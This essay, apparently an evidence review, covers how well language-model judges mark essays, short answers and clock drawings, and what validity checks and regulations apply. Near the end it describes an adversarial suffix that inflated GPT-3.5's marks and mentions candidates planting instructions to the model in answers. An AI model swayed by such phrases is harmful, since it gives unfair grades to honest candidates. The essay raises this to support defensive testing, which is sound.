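| Essays, course guidance | −0.10 | 0.05 |
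| Essays, guidance and scored examples | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The models clearly pass on everything except the essays. On the plots, they agreed with the human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other, which was about 0.8 for individual plots. People were more accurate on the school and textbook questions. A human marker was off by 5% of the available marks on average, measured against the majority of three markers. The average of the five models was off by 13% without a solution and 8% with one.

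The false solutions, which contained a deliberate error such as a changed sign or a number ten times too large, raised the average error to 32% of the available marks. On five longer questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. The false solutions had much less effect on the order of the answers, and the average of the five models' marks still had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human marks.

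Some of the errors fit the critics' account. On 13 one-mark calculations, all five models accepted a wrong answer that had suitable units and a believable size. One answer gave the force on the floor of a swimming pool but left out the pressure of the air above the water. When the prompt included the correct solution, the number of these cases fell to two.

These results may overstate how well the marks order people's work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the exam, school and textbook questions, so Yeadon and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound on what a teacher should expect with real students. The plots came from both students and AI systems, and the students' plots averaged 64.3 out of 70, compared with 40.7 for the AI systems' plots. A marker would get much of the order right just by telling the two groups apart.

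Disagreement between the models was sometimes a useful warning of error. On the school and textbook questions, the fifth of answers on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the total error. On the essays, selecting essays at random would have caught more of the error than selecting them by disagreement.

### Essays that people could not rank either

The essay set had 55 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people marked every script. The models marked the scripts first without guidance, then with the human markers' guidance, and finally with that guidance plus example scripts and their human marks. The table's averages and spreads pool all the models' marks, and its last two columns compare the average of the five models with the average of the human markers.

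| Marks | Mean | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 (between two people) | 0.05 (between two people) |

With the examples, the models put the work in an order no better than random, even though their average came within about two marks of the human average and their error was less than half the usual difference between two people. Those two figures alone would make the marking look excellent.

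That is how a producer of plausible marks would behave. But the human markers' orders were almost unrelated to each other as well. The reliability of a single human mark was 0.035, on a scale where 1 means that markers always agree. Averaging five markers helps, by the same formula as averaging repeated runs of a model. Even so, a judge that perfectly measured whatever the markers had in common would be expected to reach a correlation with their average of only

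$$\sqrt{\frac{5(0.035)}{1+4(0.035)}} \approx 0.39.$$

A good but imperfect judge, whose scores correlated at 0.7 with that common part, would reach a correlation of about 0.27. With 55 scripts, the measured correlation would be statistically indistinguishable from zero about half the time.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of about 0.11 for the correlation between a sixth human marker's scores and the average of the other five. The models' correlations without guidance ranged from −0.01 to 0.15, so they did roughly as well as another person would have. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models are worse than people at ranking essays.

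The human markers gave the essays written by AI systems almost the same average mark as the students' essays (66.4 and 66.2). The models gave the AI-written essays lower marks in nearly every condition. If the models simply rewarded predictable text, we might expect them to give these essays higher marks, although Yeadon and colleagues did not measure how predictable the essays were.

### Psychology essays at three universities

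Formal degree marks are moderated, so they should be a more reliable reference. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a Cambridge-led team collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for their degrees. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked them again, and the team combined the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. In the table, weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight.

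| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

All three rank correlations are well above what chance would produce with this many essays, so the models were ordering the essays by something related to the human marks, though only loosely at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise had no second set of independent human marks for these essays, so the team compared the kappas with typical agreement between essay markers. It considered the kappa at Cambridge close to the human level and the other two below it.

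The researchers suspect that results differed between the universities because of their range of grades, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026). The range was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. That could explain the differences in agreement on degree class, because a marker who gives everyone a middling mark is right more often when most students deserve one. But it can't easily explain the rank correlations, because a narrow range makes essays harder to put in order, and Cambridge had the highest correlation. The type of work may matter more, since the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework. Human markers could also have lowered the correlations by marking some assignments more strictly than others.

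The team tried 27 prompts per model and used 153 of the essays to choose the best one. The final results included those same essays, so the figures may be slightly too high. Some of the prompts told the model how marks are usually distributed, so a realistic average from one of them would show very little about how well the model marks.

When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, between 84% and 99% of the marks were identical, depending on the model. The models agreed with each other more closely than with the human markers, although all three models chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays. As with the decision models discussed earlier, some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

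The models all tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences, used a wider range of words or had more words connecting ideas. These features were weakly related to the models' marks, with vocabulary the strongest, and had almost no relation to the human marks. The researchers did not edit essays to test whether the features caused the higher marks. A wide vocabulary usually makes a text less predictable, so this result doesn't look like likelihood bias.

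### School essays and the models' own feedback

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six GPT and Llama models on two sets of essays by school pupils and one by university students learning English. Two people had marked every school essay, and they agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.72 on both sets. No model had a kappa above 0.30 with either marker. On the university students' essays, which had one human mark each, the highest kappa for any model was 0.34.

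Kappa makes the models' ordering look worse than it was. With $r$ for the Pearson correlation between two sets of marks, $s_m$ and $s_h$ for their standard deviations, and $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ for their means, weighted kappa with squared penalties is

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_m s_h}{s_m^2 + s_h^2 + (\bar m - \bar h)^2}.$$

A marker who is harsh or uses too little of the scale gets a lower kappa even if they order the work perfectly. On one set of school essays, Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57 with the first human marker, while the two human markers had a correlation of 0.72. The model was worse at ordering the essays than the second human marker, but by much less than you would think from the kappas.

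Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini's correlation on the same essays was 0.34, while the much older Llama 2 reached 0.54. But GPT-5 mini is a small model, and none of the six was trained for this task.

Mathew and colleagues found that the models tended to overrate short, undeveloped essays and to penalise minor language errors in good long ones. This seems to contradict OpRaise, whose models gave extra credit for length. The human marks may explain the difference. In the school essays, human marks rose steeply with length, so a model that rewarded length less than people did would overrate short essays. In the psychology essays, human marks hardly depended on length, so a model that rewarded length even slightly would give it too much credit.

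The models' marks matched their own feedback, which was mostly critical for essays with low marks and mostly positive for essays with high marks. On one set of school essays, this pattern was clear for content and organisation but irregular for word choice and sentence fluency. Mathew and colleagues take the consistency as evidence that models can reliably support essay marking. But the prompt asked for the mark and its explanation together, and models can write reasons to fit a wrong mark, so someone would have to check the feedback against the essay.

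### Is left-to-right training to blame?

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) argues that models mark badly because developers train them to predict the next token. The evidence is a meta-analysis of 890 results from eight studies, which all used the same ten short-answer questions for school pupils. Hardy compares decoder-only models with encoders. A *decoder-only* model, such as GPT or Llama, reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next. An *encoder*, such as BERT, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and researchers then usually train it to output a mark.

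Hardy reports that decoder-only models trail encoders by 0.37. The analysis used a transformed scale of weighted kappa, $z = \operatorname{atanh}(\kappa)$, on which the gap was about 0.39, so the reported 0.37 is not a difference in kappa itself. For example, an encoder with a kappa of 0.75 has a $z$ of 0.97. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.58, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.52, so the gap in kappa at that level is about 0.23. The estimate also ranges from 0.14 to 0.46 across seven versions of the statistical model, and in four of them the 95% interval includes zero. Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of the estimates and to ignore their size.

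Differences in training are a simpler explanation for even the direction of the gap between encoders and decoders. By the counts in Hardy's summary of the studies, all of the roughly 320 encoder results came from models that researchers had trained on marked answers to these questions. Only 80 of the 570 decoder results did, and the rest came from models that were only prompted. The analysis tries to adjust for training, but only one of the eight studies tested both designs, so there is little data for separating the effect of the design from the effect of the extra training. One study that used only prompts supplied 360 of the decoder results, with a median kappa of just 0.45. Many of the decoder models, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are also old.

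A fair test would train both designs on the same marked answers and compare models of similar size. A win for encoders wouldn't support the claim that token prediction cannot measure quality, because encoders are also first trained to predict tokens from context, with no term for quality. After training on human marks, they reached median kappas of about 0.7 in these studies.

Hardy's other results are harder to explain by training alone. Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions in every version of the analysis. One reading question asked pupils to name a character trait of a girl called Rose. Human markers had a kappa of 0.968 with each other, while the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. When Hardy tried the question, models often accepted answers such as "frustrated", which describes a passing mood. So a model may mark a question poorly even when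 people agree closely on it. Across the ten questions, Hardy found no relation between human agreement and model agreement, but ten questions are too few to rule one out.

### Marks pulled to the middle

In all the essay studies outside Durham, models gave the best work lower marks than people did and the worst work higher marks. In OpRaise, model marks averaged several points below the human mark for essays that people gave a 75, and several points above it for essays that people gave a 50.

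*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from Cardiff University. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. In most conditions, the models' average overall mark was within about five marks of the human average of 66, but model and human marks for individual essays differed by as much as 24. The researchers estimate that a model would give about 66 to an essay that human markers gave 50, and about 67 to one they gave 80. Adding human marks and feedback to the prompts as a guide improved the models' marking only modestly and inconsistently.

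Alexandru Marcoci, one of the OpRaise researchers, told the University of Cambridge that human assessors judge each essay on its merits, while AI marks are "based on statistical predictions". Statistical prediction does pull marks toward the middle, but this happens with every good predictor of an uncertain mark, not only language models.

Let $S$ be the mark a person gives and $W$ the essay. The variance of the marks splits into two parts:

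$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[S\mid W]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid W)\big].$$

This is the *law of total variance*, which also gave the earlier split for written analyses. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is $E[S\mid W]$, the average mark that people would give the essay, and its variance is the first term on the right. The second term measures how much people disagree about the same essay. It is positive whenever they disagree, so the best predictions then vary less than the marks.

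For example, suppose a third of essays are weak, a third middling and a third strong. Markers give only 50, 60 or 70, with these probabilities:

| Essay | 50 | 60 | 70 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 55 |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65 |

The human marks have a variance of 60, of which 16.7 comes from differences between essays and 43.3 from differences between markers. The best predictions have a variance of only 16.7. They put the three kinds of essay in the right order, but none of the predictions is a 70, the mark people give to 30% of the essays.

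A user might try to fix this by stretching the predictions until their spread matches that of the human marks, which turns them into 50.5, 60 and 69.5. The next table compares the original predictions, the stretched predictions and a second human marker's marks with the first marker's marks.

| Marker | Standard deviation | Average mark for essays the first marker gave 70 | Correlation with first marker | Average squared error |
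|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 4.1 | 62.8 | 0.53 | 43 |
| Stretched prediction | 7.7 | 65.3 | 0.53 | 57 |
| Second human marker | 7.7 | 62.8 | 0.28 | 87 |

Stretching the marks doesn't change their order, but it increases the average squared error. It may still be worthwhile if the university needs to award some firsts.

In the last row, the second human marker uses the full scale but still gives an average of 62.8 to essays that the first marker gave 70. Some essays get a very high mark from one person partly because that marker happened to be generous, so a second marker tends to give them a lower one. OpRaise, Kay and colleagues, and Mathew and colleagues all sorted essays by the human mark and looked at how far the model's marks differed from it. Part of the gap they found would also appear with a second human marker. The problem is probably worse in the Cardiff study, where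 one person marked each essay and the researchers used those marks to pick essays from across the range. Sorting the essays by the model's mark would also be a useful check. In the example, essays with a predicted mark of 65 get an average of exactly 65 from people.

### How much should the marks shrink?

The variance argument also says how much compression to expect. With $P$ for the best prediction, the covariance of $P$ and $S$ equals the variance of $P$, so their correlation is

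$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{s_P\,s_S} = \frac{s_P}{s_S}.$$

The standard deviation of the best predictions, divided by that of the human marks, should equal the correlation between them. In the example both are 0.53. If the ratio for a model's marks is lower than the correlation, the marks are too close to the average, and if it is higher, the high and low marks are more extreme than the model's ability to judge the essays justifies.

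In OpRaise, single models' marks had between 47% and 82% of the spread of human marks, and the combined marks had rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.65. These figures are roughly what we would expect from the argument, although the combined marks are only a rough guide to each model. Gemini's 47% spread at Cambridge looks too narrow next to a correlation of 0.65, and Claude's 82% at Nottingham looks too wide next to 0.50.

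In Durham, the marks from the models with examples had 70% of the spread of the human marks but almost no correlation with them. The best predictor with so little information would have given every script nearly the same mark. The Cardiff marks seem to have a similar fault. For each extra mark a human gave, a model's mark rose by only 0.038. In a simple regression, that slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread. On the separate criteria, the models' marks had 28% to 76% of the human spread, which would imply correlations between 0.05 and 0.14. This is a rough calculation, because Kay and colleagues fitted a more complicated model, but it suggests that the marks were too spread out for how weakly they were related to the human marks, so stretching them would not help.

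The argument applies to judges whose printed mark works like a best guess. A judge that sampled its mark from the experts' distribution would keep the full spread of marks but make larger errors. Real judges may also avoid extreme marks for other reasons. Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics with words such as "excellent" and "outstanding" give a model too little information to tell the top bands apart.

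### Clock drawings at the ends of the scale

Compression matters most where people act on extreme scores. In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores it from 0, for something unrecognisable, to 5, for an accurate clock. Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level. They compared the results with those of image models they had trained on human scores.

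GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best trained model at 91%. But it gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 worst drawings and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 best. The scale explains part of this, because any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high. Still, GPT-5 erred toward the middle of the scale in 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the best trained model.

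GPT-5 made different errors at the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, it gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two of the 100 that deserved a 1. It could tell these groups apart to some extent, but its standard for a 0 was very strict. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. A bias against 5s would lower both numbers but wouldn't reverse their order, so the model seems to have been unable to tell the top two levels apart.

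Whether such errors harm a patient depends on where the cut-off is. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't affect whether the patient is referred. A clinic that tracked the severity of impairment would still lose information. Errors that cross the cut-off do more harm. Gemini gave 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, compared with 19% for GPT-5, so a clinic that relied on Gemini would refer most of its healthy patients.

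Adding 30 scored examples to GPT-5's prompt reduced its average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points. With these examples, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the best drawings, up from 22%, but only 41% of the worst, up from 35%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt made the scores worse, which counts against the idea that the model was cautious about making a diagnosis. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues suspect that preference training passes on human raters' reluctance to use extreme scores, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

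## What would justify using such a score in an assessment?

Agreement between model judges and human markers varies so much from task to task that a school can't rely on a general figure to decide whether to use a model judge. Exam designers start from the decision the score will inform, because in testing theory validity is a property of a particular use or interpretation of a score, not of the marker. The same set of essay marks might be good evidence that one school's pupils write better on average than another's, but poor grounds for failing any one of those pupils.

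The theory treats random error as a problem of reliability and bias as a problem of validity, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*

### What should change the mark, and what shouldn't

Exam designers call the quality a test is supposed to measure its *construct*. A valid mark should change when the construct changes and stay put when only something else does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that most research on model judges has tested only whether marks stay put. They therefore measure two probabilities:

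$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{edit that changes the right verdict}).$$

A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both judges are useless, and both would have the same average of $S$ and $R$, so Chen and colleagues report $S$ and $R$ separately.

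The seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Harmless edits changed features such as clause order or formality. Other edits changed the claim itself, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or adding that a method works "substantially and consistently". Human annotators, rather than a model, decided whether each edit made the claim go too far.

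When the researchers compared the judges at settings where $S$ was at least 0.90, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed the verdict did. The judges noticed edits that broadened a claim about 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more confident. The researchers asked for graded scores and applied the cutoff themselves, so some scores may have moved in the right direction without crossing it.

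An instrument can measure without judging, so what matters about a judge's token probabilities is which changes to an essay alter them.

### Four assumptions about model judges

In a paper at the AI conference NeurIPS, Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind using models as judges: that a model judge can stand in for human judgment, is a capable evaluator, can work at scale, and is cost-effective.

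The next-token argument most directly challenges the assumption about capability. A judge that prints a likely mark might make little use of the criteria in its prompt. Feuer and colleagues looked for signs of this by having judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The scores on the five criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 71% with reasoning and up to 90% without it. The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria, since the scores for most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93.

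Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for each question, so even a careful judge's verdicts would not fit one formula with fixed weights. The high correlations are harder to justify. A school that reports separate marks for argument and style needs evidence that the two marks measure different things.

The argument does less to undermine the assumption that judges can stand in for people, because a likely mark may well be the mark a person would give. Chehbouni and colleagues object instead that the human marks may be a poor standard. Their example is fluency in SummEval, the set of news summaries that several earlier experiments used. The original annotators rated the grammar and writing of individual sentences from 1 to 5, seeing five summaries at a time. Later studies gave model judges other definitions,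 other scales, or one summary at a time. A correlation between the two sets of marks can then be hard to interpret, because the people and the model were given different tasks.

Using model judges at scale brings an indirect risk, because developers also use them to train other models, and a judge's preference for familiar wording could spread to those models. A judge's training data may also have included public test sets. The assumption about cost doesn't depend on next-token prediction. Chehbouni and colleagues question it because the price of running a judge leaves out its energy use and the effect on people who mark for a living.

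### A judge can be consistent and biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine developers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. A judge that doesn't care about position should then choose the answer in first place half the time. The measure of position bias is the distance from one half:

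$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5|.$$

On a set of conversations called MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the 16 judges that took both tests, at 0.992, but also the worst position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Both would look excellent to a user who only reran them on the same pairs in the same order. The other judges showed that high repeat reliability and high position bias need not go together, with Claude Opus 4.6 having a position bias of only 0.004.

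An essay marked on its own has no position, but a reward for length or formal wording would survive repetition in the same way.

The study has a second warning, about percentages of agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

On MT-Bench, each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its percentage of agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of 0.511.

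Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, which explains only about half of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, because the possible verdicts are A, B and a tie. At that rate, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.511, which corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all pairs. The two figures differ because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the human marker called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Ignoring ties therefore accounts for roughly the other half of the gap. A supplier's "85% agreement" means little to a school unless it knows which work the supplier counted and how often two markers would agree by chance.

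A judge that does well on one kind of work may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which compares their judgments with human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether they favor correct answers. The researchers turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so those models might do better in ordinary use.

### Right marks for the wrong reasons

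*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses researchers who use language models to label texts, for example by the moral values they express. The model's labels may match a trained person's even when the model has relied on a feature that merely correlates with the right label.

The clearest case in the paper is an older experiment on whether one sentence implies another. Sentences that imply each other often share words, so a model can do well by counting shared words. That shortcut fails on a pair like "The teacher praised the pupil" and "The pupil praised the teacher". The problem had not shown up in the earlier agreement, but on test items built to defeat the shortcut, the models' accuracy fell below 10%, while experts scored 97%.

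People and a model can rely on the same misleading cue. In a study of speed dating that Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, which it wasn't in these conversations. This was one small and difficult prediction task, but comparing a model's scores with examiners' scores could mislead in the same way if the examiners, like the model, all give higher marks for a confident tone.

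Test sets can contain shortcuts too. Chen and colleagues wrote simple rules that used only surface features such as length, and the rules matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets of answer pairs. Guessing would match about 50%. A judge could score above chance on those sets without assessing anything the labels were meant to capture.

Pita treats agreement with people only as evidence of reliability. Chehbouni and colleagues count it as one of several kinds of evidence for validity, which seems fairer. If the human markers are good, agreement with them rules out many bad judges, but it can't rule out a judge that relies on a shortcut that works for the essays in the test.

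Pita's remedy is to split the construct into parts, have the model quote the text that supports its answer on each part, and combine the answers using a rule that people wrote. To assess whether an essay supports its argument, a school could ask whether it makes a claim, whether it offers evidence, and whether the evidence is relevant to the claim, and give credit only if all three answers are yes. An essay full of impressive but irrelevant statistics should fail the last question. A written rule also prevents the kind of unexplained overall verdict that Feuer and colleagues found.

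The model could still use a shortcut to answer one of the smaller questions, but a reader can check the quotation. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), a later paper on the same method, notes that passing such a test doesn't show that the scores predict anything else or hold for other groups of people.

### What item response theory adds

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that exam boards use to separate how able a candidate is from how hard the questions are. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one of these models to judges. The pieces of work take the place of the candidates, and different wordings of the marking prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that work $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ with prompt $p$ is

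$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of the work. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more has a 50% chance, so higher thresholds mean stricter marking. The *discrimination* $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the score responds to quality.

For example, an essay might have $\theta = 0.5$ and a prompt might have $\alpha = 2$, with thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1.5 for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The chance of at least a 4 is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and the chance of a 5 is $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 0.12, so the chance of exactly a 4 is the difference, 0.61. The table compares this prompt with one whose thresholds are all 0.8 higher and one whose discrimination is only 0.8. The last column gives the chance that a weaker essay, with $\theta = -0.5$, outscores the first if the judge samples one score for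 each.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Weaker essay wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 3.80 | 11% |
| Stricter | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 3.15 | 12% |
| Less discriminating | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 3.56 | 28% |

The stricter prompt lowers the essay's most likely score from 4 to 3 but ranks the two essays almost as well as before. A school could correct for the lower score by moving the grade boundaries. Moving them could not fix the scores from the less discriminating prompt, even though its expected score is closer to the original.

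Choi and colleagues made small changes to each prompt, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They required the spread of quality within each score to vary by less than 10% between versions of the prompt. They also required a *marginal reliability* above 0.7, meaning that more than 70% of the variation in the quality estimates reflects differences between pieces of work rather than uncertainty. GPT-4o met both standards on three of the four SummEval criteria. On a set of conversations judged on five criteria, only two of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion met both.

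Calling $\theta$ "quality" overstates what it measures. The item response model estimates $\theta$ from the judge's scores, so if a judge always rewards length, longer essays get a higher $\theta$. Choi and colleagues compare the judge with people in a second stage, but only on the range and distribution of their estimates, not on how they rank the work. A judge that exactly reversed the human ranking could still get a perfect result at that stage. Item response theory is useful for finding out whether a judge is strict, vague or sensitive to its prompt, but a school still needs other evidence about what the judge responds to.

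### Six checks before using a judge

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) likewise recommends reporting separate kinds of evidence about a judge on the task it will be used for. For marking, the experiments so far suggest six checks, which a school or exam board should run with the model, prompt and scale it plans to use.

| Check | Warning sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the same work several times | The marks vary | Random error |
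| Reverse or relabel the scale | Converted marks change more than on a plain repeat | A preference for certain numbers |
| Reword the work but keep its quality | The marks change | A reward for predictable or formal wording |
| Damage the argument but keep the style | The marks stay the same | Reliance on style or another shortcut |
| Rank work alongside several experts | The model agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other | Plausible marks in a poor order |
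| Compare errors between groups of candidates | One group gets lower marks than experts would give | Bias against that group |

The order of the checks matters because each depends on the ones before it. Researchers have to subtract the variation between plain repeats from the later results, as in the scale-reversal experiments. A judge that reacts to harmless rewording will also appear to detect a damaged argument, when it may only be reacting to a change in the text. Norman and colleagues suggest at least three repeat runs, and two sets of work with different kinds of labels.

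Tests of rewording should include attempts to cheat. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers searched for words that would raise GPT-3.5's marks for summaries. Adding "continuous superexcellently conformant uncontradictory" to the end of the summaries raised the average mark from 3.02 to 4.85 out of 5. That phrase may not work on a current model, but candidates would have a strong incentive to find others and share them online. They might also write instructions to the model in their answers.

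Experts must agree that this kind of damage lowers the quality. For example, a tester could attach each piece of evidence to the wrong claim, or change "in one small trial" to "in every trial", and leave the rest of the essay unchanged. Thelwall's paper about surgeons and squirrels was an improvised version of this check, and GPT-4 failed it.

The school should compare the scores with experts' marks on new work, not on the essays it used to choose the prompt. The experts should mark independently so that the school can check whether they agree with each other, since the Durham essay markers did not.

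The last check can reveal a problem that does not show up in the overall average. Suppose a judge gives marks that are 2 points too low to the 20% of candidates who write in a regional dialect, and 0.5 points too high to everyone else. The average error is zero. Exam researchers look for such differences, which they call *differential rater functioning*.

Hiding candidates' names doesn't prevent this, because a candidate's language can itself trigger the bias. Morley and Walland cite a study in which GPT-4 chose positive adjectives for African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but chose adjectives that matched old negative stereotypes when the prompt contained only phrases in African American English.

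Pita describes a similar problem with interviews. Four models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, and the best model's errors differed between groups of people on ten of 19 labels. The errors on educational ambition were large enough to reverse a real pattern. A smaller model trained on human labels had this problem on only one label, so the task itself did not cause the problem. The comparison also requires human marks that are fair to each group. Several British studies that Morley and Walland review found no bias by sex or gender in exam marking, but a school should not assume that its own markers are unbiased.

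### Different uses need different evidence

A judge that fails one of these checks may still be good enough for some purposes. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) argues that there should be more evidence for using AI when the stakes are higher and when the AI has more influence on the result.

**Comparing AI systems on average** doesn't require precise individual scores, because random errors mostly average out. If single scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two systems' averages over 500 answers each has a standard error of only about 0.06. Averaging doesn't remove bias, so if the judge favours one system's style by 0.2 points, that system will look clearly better even when the two are equally good. It therefore matters more that the judge treats the systems alike than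 that any single score is right.

**Flagging scripts for a second look** leaves the first mark to a person. If examiners have seriously mismarked 500 of 10,000 scripts, and a model flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest, it flags 1,250 scripts, of which 300 are mismarked. Checking 1,250 scripts at random would find only about 60. A model can be useful here even if its own marks would make poor grades, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the examiners. The second examiner should mark without seeing the model's mark, since they may otherwise just agree with it.

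The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which an AI system matched benchmark marks on more than 91% of responses and referred those where its confidence was low to people. Using scores this way requires stronger evidence than having people look at every response, because nobody sees the ones that the system marks wrongly with high confidence. The association, which represents people who work with assessment technology, doesn't report how much agreement would be expected by chance.

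**Giving feedback** depends less on the exact mark. The comments have to be true of the essay and useful to its writer. A pupil or teacher can often check them against the text, and can ignore a bad suggestion without losing much, though a weaker pupil may not recognise one.

**Awarding a grade** requires all six checks, with particular attention to work near the grade boundaries. An exam board also needs someone who is responsible for the grade and can correct it. Williamson finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking of high-stakes qualifications. The board would need evidence for its own candidates, subject and type of question.

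### The rules in England and the European Union

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels. Its policy paper on AI gives two reasons: its rules require a human judgment in marking decisions, and it considers the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency too great for such a high-stakes process (Ofqual, 2024). The first reason comes partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person, which excludes a model however accurate it is (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*).

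Williamson extends the rule to AI as the "sole or primary marker", so an exam board could not comply by having a person glance over marks a model had already assigned. AI may still support human markers, and Ofqual encourages research into using it for quality assurance. Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 but described its regulatory approach as unchanged in the announcement, which is reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

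The European Union permits AI marking but regulates it. The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. In education, these uses include systems that "evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media & Learning, 2026). This clearly covers systems that award grades, and it can cover feedback tools that assess pupils and decide what they should study next.

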